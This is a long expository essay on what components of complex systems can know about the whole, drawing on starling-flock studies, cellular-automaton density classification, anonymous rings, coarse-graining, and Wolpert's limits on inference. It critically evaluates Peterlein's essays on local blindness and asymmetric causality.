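# Local blindness and asymmetric causality: what observers inside a complex system can know and how levels influence each other

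## The two claims and the terms they need

A complex system consists of many parts whose interactions produce a stable order without central control. In the University of Bristol's *Using reason to define a complex system*, Professor Ladyman gives the example of a flock of birds that splits in front of a skyscraper and closes up behind it, with no group plan. Such systems raise the questions of how much a part can find out about the whole and whether the whole influences its parts in the same way they influence it. Starlings are a good first case because physicists have tracked their flocks bird by bird.

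Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007), in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, photographed flocks of up to 2,600 starlings over Termini station in Rome and reconstructed the birds' positions in three dimensions. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly ahead of it or behind it, whereas birds far away lie equally in all directions. The team took the point at which this pattern fades as the range of the interaction between birds. In metres, the range varied with the density of the flock. As a number of birds, it stayed at six or seven. So each starling seems to respond to a fixed number of neighbours, however far apart they fly. (This is an inference from where the birds sit in the flock. Nobody watched one bird respond to another.)

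Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings*, filmed 12 turns at 170 frames per second and ranked the birds in each flock by when they turned. A few birds close to one another began each turn, which then passed from bird to bird at 10 to 20 metres per second. The distance it covered grew in proportion to time, and the last birds turned almost as sharply as the first. The usual models of flocking, in which each bird nudges its heading towards those of its neighbours, predict instead that the signal's reach grows only with the square root of time and that the signal dies out on the way.

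Researchers still dispute why real flocks do better. The team's theory gives each bird a resistance to changing how tightly it turns, which makes the signal travel as a wave. But *Collective Turns in Spinless Flocks* (Lizárraga and de Aguiar, 2025) reports that later experiments failed to find two peaks that the theory predicts in the frequencies of the birds' velocity fluctuations. In that paper's model, the wave arises because attention is not always mutual. Bird A may count B among its nearest neighbours while B does not count A.

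The turn also changes the bird's situation. *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks* (Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues, 2014) reports that each bird follows a curve of the same radius around its own centre, rather than around a common centre as the parts of an aeroplane do. After a turn of 120 degrees, the birds that flew in front of a given starling fly to its right. Turns start near the sparse side tips of the flock, where the risk from predators is higher. By the end of the turn, the birds from those tips are at the front and back, and other birds are at the sides. A starling that only kept up with half a dozen neighbours therefore ends up with a new place in the flock and a new level of danger.

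Local blindness is the claim that a component, such as this starling, has no access to the global state it helps produce. Asymmetric causality is the claim that the parts' influence on the whole differs in kind or strength from the whole's influence on the parts.

### Where the names come from

Neither name is an established term. Both come from essays that Frank Peterlein publishes online beside a repository of simulations. In the versions of April 2026, local blindness and asymmetric causality stand in a list of three constraints that he finds at every scale of organisation, from neurons in a brain to people in a society. The remaining item is critical thresholds, points at which a collective state changes suddenly. Peterlein, in *systems and intelligence*, calls the project a thought experiment developed "in collaboration with AI", and he still invites peer review. Peterlein adds in the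 repository's introduction that it may contain errors or untested hypotheses. The essays are one author's unreviewed work, then, and carry no weight as evidence. Their use is that they put into words, rather boldly, what many people loosely assume about complex systems, and the result is definite enough to test. Five claims matter most:

1. No component has access to the global state.
2. The reason is complexity: the global state is too complex for any component to represent.
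3. Upward influence is statistical and gradual, while downward influence is abrupt and coercive.
4. Transfer entropy, a measure of how far one variable's past improves the prediction of another, captures the asymmetry.
5. Blindness may be a precondition of global order.

The claims about access and abruptness are in *The Mechanics of Emergence*, and those about complexity and the precondition are in *Local Causality and Invisible Consequences*. Peterlein proposes transfer entropy in *The Fractal Architecture of Emergence*, where he also acknowledges that matching the scales mathematically is "a research direction, not a completed proof".

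His main support for the claim about access is a series of simulations. A simulated bird steers by its neighbours, an oscillator adjusts its rhythm to the oscillators coupled to it, and a grain of sand topples when the slope is too steep. None of them has a variable that stands for the flock, the common rhythm or the avalanche, because the programmer left it out. The simulations therefore show that order can arise among blind components, but not that components in nature are blind. A modeller can also include such a variable. Lizárraga and de Aguiar made every simulated bird drift towards the average position of the entire flock. When they set the strength of that pull to zero, the birds still aligned, but the distances between them kept growing and the flock was liable to disperse. With a weak pull, the flock held together and turned much as starlings do. With a strong pull, the birds flew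 nearly parallel paths, unlike starlings.

The same result bears on the claim that blindness is a precondition of order. Peterlein thinks that a market could not form a price if all traders knew the effect of their own trades, and that an ant colony could not adapt to a blocked path if every ant knew the best one. In the flock model, a little global information helps, but a lot makes the simulated flock less like real ones. This is only one model, and the global pull is an assumption built into it; real starlings may keep together by staying close to their neighbours. Still, the result suggests that it is better to ask how much global information a system can use than whether its components have any.

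Peterlein's example of abruptness is a turning flock, in which "each bird must follow". In *Black Swans and Downward Causation* he extends the idea to network cascades, which he describes as overriding what the individual nodes were doing. The starling measurements fit this badly. A single wave of turning carries the influence of the first few birds up to the flock's heading and carries the new heading down to the last birds. It runs at one speed, so the downward influence is no more abrupt than the upward influence. Peterlein himself supplies the deeper objection in *Emergence & Downward Causation*, where he writes that only the positions of its neighbours act on a simulated bird, and that "swarm formation" is only a description of those positions. He calls causality "technically micro-local" but keeps downward causation, the influence of a whole on its components, as a useful pattern of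 explanation, and it is hard to see how a pattern of explanation could force components to do anything.

The essays use "asymmetric causality" in three senses, which is part of the trouble. Sometimes it means that small causes have large effects: damage to a few cubic millimetres of brainstem can abolish consciousness, while some patients keep language and personality after losing half the brain. Sometimes it means that effects cannot be traced back to their causes, as when a colony of ants settles on a path and nobody can tell which ant's scent trail decided it. And sometimes it means that upward and downward influence differ. Only this third sense compares levels, and it is the one used in the definition above. The first sense also conflicts with the third, because if one grain of sand can set off an avalanche across the entire pile, upward influence is not always gradual.

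### The terms

A *component* is one of the interacting parts of a system, such as a cell, a trader or a starling. The *micro-state* is the complete description of all components at one moment. If only position and velocity matter, the micro-state of a flock of 2,600 birds consists of 15,600 numbers, six for each bird.

A *macro-variable* is a quantity that one can compute from the micro-state and that many micro-states share. The flock's velocity is an example: Attanasi and colleagues define it as the average of the velocities of all $N$ birds,

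$$\mathbf{V}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{v}_i(t),$$

and if two birds swap velocities, the micro-state changes and the average does not. *Coarse-graining* is the rule that maps micro-states to values of the macro-variable. Here the rule is "add up the velocities and divide by $N$". Another rule, such as "report the width of the flock", gives a different macro-variable for the same birds.

A *level* is a set of variables that describe a system at one degree of detail, together with the regularities among them. In a gas, pressure, volume and temperature form one level, along with the gas law that connects them. The positions and velocities of the molecules form another, along with the laws of mechanics. A higher level is useful because its few variables can replace many lower-level ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence similarly,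 as new properties that people can describe with a few effective variables instead of a high-dimensional mechanism.

"Global state" can mean the micro-state or a macro-variable, and the difference matters a great deal. No starling could keep track of the 15,600 numbers in the flock's micro-state, but the flock's velocity, a macro-variable, is only three numbers.

An *observer* is a component, or a group of components, whose state comes to carry information about something else. A starling that has just veered left because its neighbours did is an observer of those neighbours in this thin sense, whatever goes on in its head. *Mutual information* gives the amount. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

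$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$, the Shannon entropy, is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits and $H(X \mid Y)$ is what remains of it once $Y$ is known.

Suppose a flock turns left or right with equal probability, so that the uncertainty about its turn is one bit. Suppose also that any given bird, a moment later, flies the flock's way nine times in ten. Someone who sees only that bird still has an uncertainty of

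$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the bird's heading and the flock's turn share about 0.53 bits. If the bird agreed with the flock only half the time, they would share nothing; if it always agreed, a full bit.

In real flocks, the headings of individual birds differ little from that of the flock. If "access" means carrying information, every starling has a good deal of access to this macro-variable, and the claim that no component has any is false. Peterlein must have a stronger sense of access in mind and mean that nothing inside the bird represents the flock as such. He does say that the simulated bird "has no variable called 'flock.'" No one can tell from flight paths whether a starling's brain contains such a representation.

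Mutual information is the same in both directions, which limits its use in studying asymmetric causality. The 0.53 bits are as much information about the bird as about the flock, and they don't show which influenced the other. One way to find out is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside its usual causes to see what else changes. Lizárraga and de Aguiar rotated one simulated bird's intended direction of flight by hand and watched the others follow. Setting a macro-variable is more awkward. Changing a flock's average velocity requires changing the velocities of some birds, and there are many ways to choose which ones, so two experimenters who both "turn the flock left" may make quite different changes to it.

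*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter program. Peterlein uses the standard definition in *Mathematical Axioms of the Computational Ecology* and bases the claim about complexity on it. Peterlein argues that local rules are short and the patterns they produce are rich, so no component can hold a compressed version of the whole.

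The definition points the other way. If a fixed rule without randomness produces the state $x_t$ from a starting state $x_0$ in $t$ steps, then one program for $x_t$ is "apply this rule $t$ times to $x_0$", and therefore

$$K(x_t) \le K(\text{rule}) + K(x_0) + K(t) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. A rich pattern that grew from a short rule and a simple start has a low complexity, however intricate it looks. What may be long is the time it takes to run the program.

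A *cellular automaton* illustrates this. It is a grid of cells that all update by one rule from the states of their neighbours. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A few live cells can grow for hundreds of steps into a large pattern that is hard to guess from the start, yet the pattern can be specified in a few lines by giving the rule, the starting cells and the number of steps. The argument from complexity is stronger where the starting state is itself random or where noise keeps entering, as it surely does in a real flock. Even then, the argument concerns only the micro-state and leaves open whether a component could hold an average.

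### Three ways of not seeing the whole

"Not seeing the whole" covers at least three different predicaments, and the essays run them together.

One is missing input, when information arrives late or not at all. A turn spreads from neighbour to neighbour through a starling flock at 10 to 20 metres per second, so it takes between half a second and a second to reach a bird ten metres away. Until then, the bird may be flying in a direction that part of the flock has already abandoned. More connections or more time would help.

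Another is missing capacity, where the information arrives but the component cannot store it or compute with it. A starling in a flock uses information from only six or seven neighbours, though it has an unobstructed view of many more. Ballerini and colleagues suspect that the limit lies in how the bird's brain processes what it sees. They point to trained pigeons, which can tell sets of objects apart by number only when the sets have fewer than seven members. *Starling flock networks manage uncertainty in consensus at low cost* (2013) offers a rival explanation. It calculates that if attending to each neighbour takes a bird some effort, six or seven neighbours give the flock the most robustness per neighbour. Perhaps a starling could follow twelve but would gain little from it.

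The last predicament is self-inclusion, in which the observer is part of what it is trying to know. Suppose a trader sees every order in the market and has unlimited memory and computing power. She forecasts tomorrow's price and trades on the forecast, and her trade moves the price. To be correct, her forecast would have to account for its own effects. Every embedded agent, meaning an observer that also acts and is made of the same stuff as the world it models, has this problem to some degree. Peterlein comes close to this point when he writes that no system can completely compute itself, but he appeals to Gödel and Kolmogorov complexity without a derivation. Kolmogorov complexity concerns the length of a description, whereas the trader's problem is that acting on her forecast changes the price.

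The physicists who photographed the starlings from a museum terrace had none of these problems. They had a computer to store the birds' positions, they were about a hundred metres away, and their conclusions did not affect the flock. A starling with the same data and computer would still have to account for its own next move, because its neighbours respond to it.

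## What a component can compute from its neighbourhood

The update rule of a cellular automaton specifies everything that can affect a cell, whereas nobody knows exactly what information reaches a starling in a flock. Automata and networks of identical processors are therefore good for studying which limits on a component are strict and what those limits depend on.

### The dependency cone

In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, a square of 3 by 3 cells. Each of those nine cells depended in turn on its own square of nine one step earlier, and the overlapping squares together cover 5 by 5 cells. Every further step back adds a border one cell wide. So a cell's state $k$ steps from now depends only on the

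$$(2k+1)\times(2k+1)$$

cells around it. That is 9 cells for one step, 441 for ten and 40,401 for a hundred. If one stacks the squares in order of time, they form a pyramid with the cell at its tip, hence the name *dependency cone*.

On a line of cells, where each cell has two neighbours, the cone is a stretch of $2k+1$ cells. A wider neighbourhood can replace running time, because running a nearest-neighbour rule $n$ times is equivalent to running once a rule that reads $n$ cells on each side, as Fukś notes in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*.

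The cone strictly limits what a component can compute. Suppose two patterns on the grid agree on every cell in a square of $2k+1$ by $2k+1$, however they differ outside it. After one step, they still agree on every cell whose neighbours were all inside the square, and these cells form a square one cell smaller on each side. After $k$ steps, they agree at least on the middle cell, whatever the update rule. This is the *indistinguishability argument*: if two global states are the same within a component's cone, the component must act the same in both.

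On a grid of 1,001 by 1,001 cells, for example, a live cell in the corner cannot affect the central cell in fewer than 500 steps under any rule. The central cell therefore needs at least 500 steps for any task whose correct answer depends on the corner.

This is a delay, and after 500 steps the entire grid lies inside the cone. But being inside the cone doesn't guarantee that a cell affects the one at its tip. The 441 cells that can affect a Life cell over ten steps have $2^{441}$ possible patterns, and the ten steps reduce each pattern to a single bit, alive or dead, which preserves almost none of the information in the original pattern.

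### Identical nodes on a ring

Even with unlimited time and memory, a component may be unable to discover some facts about the system it belongs to. The computer scientist Dana Angluin showed this in a 1980 paper for *anonymous* networks, in which the processors, or nodes, have no names and all run the same program. Two small rings are enough to illustrate why.

One ring has three nodes and the other has six. Every node starts in the same state $s_0$ and runs the same deterministic program. In each round, a node sends one message left and one right, then moves to a new state that depends only on its old state and the two messages it received. The task is to write a program that makes the nodes in the small ring report "3" and those in the large ring report "6".

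No such program exists, and the proof is by induction. At the start, all nine nodes are in the same state. Suppose that after $t$ rounds they are all in state $s_t$. Then all nine send the same message $a$ to the left and the same message $b$ to the right. Every node therefore receives $b$ from its left neighbour and $a$ from its right neighbour, and moves to

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, b, a),$$

where $F$ is the program. So all nine nodes are in the same state after $t+1$ rounds too, and by induction after any number of rounds. If the nodes of the small ring ever report "3", the nodes of the large ring report "3" in the same round.

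After three rounds, messages from every node can have reached every other node in either ring, so the cone is no obstacle here. A message passed three places to the right returns to its sender in the small ring and reaches the opposite node in the large one. The nodes cannot tell these cases apart, even with more time, because nothing about the message or the node differs between them.

Suppose now that each node also starts with a bit: 1, 1, 0 around the small ring and 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 around the large one. By the same induction, nodes in matching positions go through the same states, so no program can make them report how many ones there are. The *proportion* of ones is two thirds in both rings, though, and the argument leaves that open. (Repeated local averaging does in fact approach it.)

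Distinct names remove the obstacle, because the induction only works if all nodes start in the same state. If each node has its own number, it can send that number to the right, pass on whatever arrives from the left, and count the rounds until its own number returns. This count is the size of the ring. Even one special node would be enough, since it could send a token around the ring and then announce the result. Storing distinct names for $n$ nodes takes up to $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ bits of memory per node.

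Nodes can use random numbers as names, but two nodes may draw the same number. If six nodes each draw a 20-bit number, the chance that any two match is about 1 in 70,000, and the counting works if none do. Among 10,000 nodes, however, about 48 pairs would match on average, and a node that shares its number stops counting too early. To choose a safe length for the numbers, the programmer needs some upper bound on the ring's size, which is part of the information the program was meant to find.

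### More ones or more zeros?

The ring argument doesn't settle whether cells can compute proportions, which is all that the *density classification problem* requires. Each cell on a ring starts as 0 or 1, and every cell should end up with whichever value was more common at the start.

The simplest candidates are the *elementary* automata, in which each cell has two possible states and its next state depends on itself and its two nearest neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, from 000 to 111, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading each rule's eight outputs as a binary number.

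The obvious rule to try is 232, under which each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, but it soon gets stuck. For example, a ring of seven cells that starts as 1110010, with four ones, becomes 1110001 after one step and then stops changing. Every cell now has at least one neighbour in its own state, so each is already in its local majority, but some of those majorities are ones and others are zeros.

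Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin proposed a better rule in 1978. A cell in state 0 takes the majority value among itself and two cells to its left, and a cell in state 1 does the same with two cells to its right. Capcarrere, Sipper and Tomassini (1996), in *Two-state, r=1 Cellular Automaton that Classifies Density*, say the rule correctly classifies about 82% of random starting patterns on a ring of 149 cells. Fukś reports that it gets about 30% wrong when the ones and zeros are nearly equal in number. Researchers also evolved rules by computer, mutating and recombining the best of each generation, and these typically reached about 80%. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* gives much higher figures, about 98% for the 1978 rule and 95% for the best evolved one, probably because its test patterns included more lopsided ones. Its evolved rules also did significantly worse on larger rings, while the 1978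 rule did about as well.

Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule succeeds on every ring. In *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules*, Chau, Siu and Yan give a short proof that covers any number of states. For two states, the proof starts by assuming that a perfect rule exists.

Such a rule can never turn a majority of zeros into a majority of ones, even for one step. The cells have no memory beyond their present states, so the rule would take the new pattern to all ones, as it does any pattern with more ones, and that would be the wrong answer. The rule must also leave a ring of all zeros or all ones unchanged. It therefore leaves the interior of any long run of zeros or ones unchanged, because a cell there has the same neighbourhood as a cell in a uniform ring.

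These two facts force the rule to keep the number of ones constant. Suppose one step of the rule increased the number of ones in some pattern. Then one could build a ring from many copies of that pattern, followed by a long run of zeros and a long run of ones, with the run lengths chosen to give zeros a slight majority. In one step, each copy would gain at least one 1, apart from some disturbance where the copies end, while the runs would change only near their ends. With enough copies, ones would become the majority, which cannot happen under a perfect rule. A pattern that loses ones leads to the same contradiction with zeros and ones swapped. But the task requires a ring with a single 1 to become all zeros, which is impossible if the number of ones never changes, so no perfect rule exists.

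The proof holds only if the rule stays the same as the ring gets larger. Chau and colleagues point out that the task is trivial with a global counter, or with a rule whose table grows with the ring.

It also needs the answer to be unanimous. Capcarrere and colleagues dropped that demand and found that rule 184 then succeeds every time. Rule 184 is also a simple model of traffic, in which a 1 is a car, a 0 is an empty space, and a car moves one place to the right whenever the space ahead is empty. The number of cars never changes. Jams (two or more ones in a row) shift to the left, gaps (two or more zeros in a row) shift to the right, and when a jam meets a gap, both shrink until at least one of them is gone. After about half as many steps as there are cells, at most one kind is left. The ring then has jams and stretches of alternating 0 and 1 if ones were in the majority, gaps instead of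 jams if zeros were, and only alternating cells if there was a tie. *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* (2001) derives two conditions for density classification, and rule 184 meets both, since it conserves the density and half of its eight outputs are ones.

Anyone who looks at the whole ring can read off the correct answer, but most cells can't tell it from their neighbourhood at a given moment. In one run by Capcarrere and colleagues, with 75 zeros and 74 ones, the final pattern alternates everywhere except at a single pair of zeros, so nearly every cell has a neighbourhood that would look the same if ones had been in the majority. But the pair keeps moving round the ring and passes every cell in turn. If each cell has an extra bit that records whether the last pair to pass was 00 or 11, then after about one and a half times as many steps as there are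 cells, all the extra bits agree with the majority and stay that way (unless there was a tie). This makes an otherwise impossible task possible, provided that the answer can be stored in the extra bit while the main pattern keeps moving.

Fukś still required a unanimous answer and one bit per cell, but ran two rules in succession. Rule 184 first removes the jams or the gaps, and then the majority rule 232 spreads what is left. On the ring where the majority rule got stuck, two steps of rule 184 turn 1110010 into 1101001 and then into 1010101. The first and last cells are neighbours on the ring, so they form a jam of two, and no two 0s are adjacent. Three steps of rule 232 then give 1101011, 1110111 and 1111111. Fukś proves that this works on a ring of any size $L$, with about $L/2$ steps of each rule.

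However, all the cells have to switch rules at the same step, and on some rings the answer is wrong if they switch before about step $L/2$. Switching later does no harm, so an upper bound on the ring's size is enough to choose the step. Identical cells cannot always compute such a bound, so the person who runs the automaton supplies this information about the whole ring.

Rules with random updates can also come close to solving the density classification problem. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) describes a family of such rules in one dimension whose probability of error can be made arbitrarily small, but not zero.

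So "a cell cannot find out which state is in the majority" is true for one bit of memory, one fixed deterministic rule and a unanimous answer, but some changes to any one of these conditions make it false. Peterlein's claim that no component has access to the global state also depends on such conditions, and it is too vague to be true or false unless we specify how much memory and time the component has and what counts as an answer.

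### Short descriptions and long computations

Peterlein's argument from complexity uses the earlier bound on Kolmogorov complexity, not voting or rings. The rule, the starting state and the number $t$ are enough to specify the state at time $t$, and writing down $t$ takes only about $\log_2 t$ bits.

Suppose an elementary automaton starts from a single 1 and runs for a million steps. The resulting pattern can be 2,000,001 cells wide. Specifying it requires 8 bits for the rule, about 20 for the number of steps, a few words for the starting state, and a simulation program whose length doesn't depend on the number of steps. The total is a tiny fraction of two million bits, even if the pattern looks random to every observer.

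A deterministic rule run for $t$ steps can add only about $\log_2 t$ bits to the complexity of the starting state, even if that state is random and however intricately the cells interact. The "richness" that *Local Causality and Invisible Consequences* attributes to the interaction must therefore come from the starting state or from outside noise.

The same essay also appeals to *computational irreducibility*, which is a claim about time. Peterlein describes it as the impossibility of computing the global state from the local rules in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For cellular automata this is wrong. To predict a Life cell 100 steps ahead, one has to update at most

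$$1^2 + 3^2 + \dots + 199^2 = 1{,}333{,}300$$

cells, one ever smaller square for each step. The sum grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps, which is polynomial, and a laptop gets through it in a moment. A Life cell cannot do it, because it has one bit of memory and no processor to spare.

*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, describes Wolfram's idea that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that they allow no shortcut. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires carrying out all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of work. By contrast, a formula gives the position of a swinging pendulum at any future time directly. Wolfram suspected from computer experiments that most automata with random-looking or complicated behaviour are irreducible. In *Coarse-graining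 of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld call the definition of irreducibility "somewhat loose", since it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Among the 256 elementary rules, they knew of a proof of irreducibility only for rule 110, which can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can.

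Irreducibility does support a weaker version of Peterlein's claim. If a system is irreducible, a component that runs no faster than the system cannot compute its exact future state before the system reaches it. But this limit concerns micro-states, and in Wolfram's account in *Observer Theory*, observers treat many micro-states as equivalent, as a piston responds to the pressure of a gas and not to the separate molecules. He also holds that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that can be predicted by a shortcut, and that observers like us depend on them.

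### Coarse views of complicated rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such pockets in all 256 elementary automata. They divided the line into blocks of $N$ cells and used a coarse-graining $P$ to turn each block into a single coarse cell. Then they asked whether the coarse cells follow an update rule of their own. If $f_A$ is the original rule and $f_B$ the coarse one, every three neighbouring blocks $x_1, x_2, x_3$ have to satisfy

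$$P\big(f_A^N(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big) = f_B\big(P(x_1),P(x_2),P(x_3)\big).$$

For every starting pattern, running the original for $N$ steps and then blurring the result must give exactly the same outcome as blurring first and then running the coarse rule for one step.

Rule 146, for example, produces a random-looking pattern in which a cell becomes 1 only if its neighbourhood is 001, 100 or 111. We can group the cells into blocks of three and set a coarse cell to 1 only if its block is 111. Under rule 146, three ones in a row arise only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. A block is therefore 111 exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 three steps earlier. This means the coarse cells follow rule 128, a very simple rule under which solid areas shrink steadily from their edges and never grow back. A small change elsewhere in the starting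 pattern can create differences that spread without limit under rule 146, but the forecast for the solid blocks stays the same.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including some that would be irreducible under Wolfram's hypothesis. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. A successful coarse-graining means only that some blurred version of the automaton follows a rule of its own, which may be as complicated as the original.

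An observer also learns little from some of the simple cases. Rule 110 never produces the string 01010, which can occur only in the starting state. If each block of five cells becomes one coarse cell, set to 1 for 01010 and to 0 for anything else, the coarse automaton is all zeros from its first step onwards. This forecast is correct, but an observer learns from it only that 01010 will not appear again. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, show that every coarse-graining to rule 0 amounts to finding a block that the automaton cannot produce. Rules 18, 54 and 126 also reduce to rule 0 in this way. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that the case of rule 110 is trivial. The reduction of rule 146 is not trivial, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

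They therefore tried a more interesting automaton with 14 states, built by Albert and Culik, that can imitate any other automaton. Its design leaves part of the rule table open. When they filled the open entries with "keep the present state", they found a coarse-graining with four states in which nothing ever changes. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them, so an observer could predict where those structures will be without following the computation. The choice of entries surely helped, so this is evidence that an irreducible system can have a useful and predictable coarse-graining, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

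Song and Grochow later repeated the search for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, using a faster algorithm that can check all blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. (They estimate that trying every coarse-graining at that size would take about $10^{27}$ years.) They found none for 20 rules: the original 16, plus rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, which they presume need larger blocks. It was still unknown whether the 16 have a coarse-graining at any size. Wolfram's claim about pockets covers every kind of shortcut, so these failures don't refute it, but this method provides no support for it in those 16 cases.

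Israeli and Goldenfeld explain their high success rate by Kolmogorov complexity, and their use of the concept directly opposes Peterlein's. The rule table for blocks of four cells has 4,096 entries of 4 bits each, or 16,384 bits, yet a short program can generate it from the 8 bits of the original rule. A table with so much structure is far easier to simplify than a random one. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a coarse-graining to two states, compared with about one in 16 million for random automata with the same number of states per block. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture, without proof, that almost all automata have a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. In their experiments, the share of rules with a coarse-graining approached 100% as the complexity of the rule table fell.

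A coarse-graining saves memory and computation. Following only the solid blocks of rule 146 requires storing a third as many cells and, over the same period, making a ninth as many updates. The dependency cone does not shrink, because one coarse step moves information by one block, which is three cells in three steps, the same speed as before.

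## Predicting a system that contains the predictor

More time, more memory or a set of names would remove most of the obstacles that cells and ring nodes face. They would not help a trader whose forecast moves the price, because she is part of the system she is trying to predict.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine can predict everything about its own future, even if classical physics holds exactly. The machine would need a complete and current description of itself, but storing that description changes the machine. In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to human choices. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and predicts that she will order tea. The scientist can predict her choice perfectly if she isn't told the prediction. But if she hears it and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist based the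 prediction on. The scientist may be able to allow for this and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. That prediction might still be false if she didn't believe it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it.

### States that look the same from inside

The same difficulty affects knowledge of the present. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, and for deterministic and random ones.

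Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, gives the core of the argument. Write $s$ for the state of the whole system and $r(s)$ for the observer's part of it. If two states $s$ and $s'$ have

$$r(s) = r(s'),$$

then the observer is in the same condition in both and cannot tell them apart. Any observer that is only part of the system has at least one such pair.

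The argument assumes that whatever the observer knows at a given moment is present in its own state at that moment. This is hard to deny, since any notebook or instrument the observer relies on counts as part of it. The argument also assumes that the system has at least two possible states that differ only outside the observer. This second assumption can fail. If a system consists of two switches wired to always agree, either switch carries complete information about both.

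An observer that cannot know a system's micro-state may still know a macro-variable perfectly. Suppose a system has three switches. The first two are free, and the third, the observer, is wired to be on exactly when the first two agree. The third switch is on whether the others are both on or both off, so its state does not determine the micro-state. But it always correctly shows whether the other two agree, which is a macro-variable. In general, an observer can know a macro-variable perfectly if all the states that look the same to it share the same value of that variable. Breuer's theorem therefore supports the claim of local blindness for micro-states but not for macro-variables.

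*Undecidable classical properties of observers* argues that an observer cannot establish whether its own observation was perfect. A second observer could check the first, but would have the same problem with its own observation.

### A device as a question and an answer

David Wolpert constructed a more general theory that treats observation, prediction and memory alike. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from the set $U$ of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. A scientist who wonders about something and reaches a conclusion is a physical object, so the question she asks and the answer she gives are both facts about the history $u$ in which she lives. An *inference device* is simply a pair of functions on $U$:

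- $X(u)$, the setup, which covers the question in her mind and the settings of any instrument or computer she uses;
- $Y(u)$, the conclusion, which is $+1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let $\Gamma(u)$ be some quantity that takes at least two values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device *infers* $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history with $X(u)=x$,

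$$Y(u) = +1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Gamma(u)=\gamma.$$

So for each question of the form "is the value $\gamma$?", some setup must guarantee a correct answer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories. With the sky as the quantity, it looks like this:

| History | Setup $X$ | Answer $Y$ | Sky $\Gamma$ |
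|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "is the sky clear?" because the device answers yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the correct answer to "is the sky cloudy?". The device therefore infers the state of the sky.

Setup 2 is odd because the device never has to look at the sky. Wolpert deliberately uses a lenient definition of knowledge, which gives a device credit even when it is right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, since a stricter definition would only give devices more ways to fail.

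The first of these results is that no device can infer the negation of its own answer. Let $\Gamma(u) = -Y(u)$, so that the value is $+1$ when the device answers no and $-1$ when it answers yes. To infer $\Gamma$, the device needs a setup $x$ for the question "is the value $+1$?". In every history with that setup, it would have to be true that

$$Y(u)=+1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad -Y(u)=+1,$$

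or in other words that the device answers yes exactly when it answers no. At least one history has the setup $x$, and in that history the condition is false. So no such setup exists.

Wolpert uses this result to argue against Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century imagined an intellect that knows every position and force and can calculate the entire future. Suppose such an intellect is inside a classical universe and is asked a yes-or-no question at 10 o'clock, which it must answer at 11. Let $H$ be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the answer is yes. The question is, "Will the universe be outside $H$ at noon?" If the intellect answers yes, the universe will be inside $H$, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside $H$, so both answers are wrong.

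The only physical fact the proof uses is that the device is part of the universe. It does not require chaos, quantum uncertainty or a limit on signal speed, and it holds even if the universe has finitely many states. More computing power makes no difference, even if the device can solve problems that no ordinary computer can. Writing the correct answer into the device's program does not help either, because the theorem concerns the answer the device finally gives. The theorem also applies if the device answers after the event, so it limits memory as much as prediction.

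A team of devices has the same problem. Where one device cannot infer a quantity, another may be able to, so Laplace could try using many intellects, with an overseer to pass each question to the right one. But the team and its overseer together form a single device with one final answer, and that device cannot infer the negation of its own answer.

### Two predictors

Wolpert's second theorem concerns whether two devices can predict each other, which is a more natural question than whether a device can predict the negation of its own answer.

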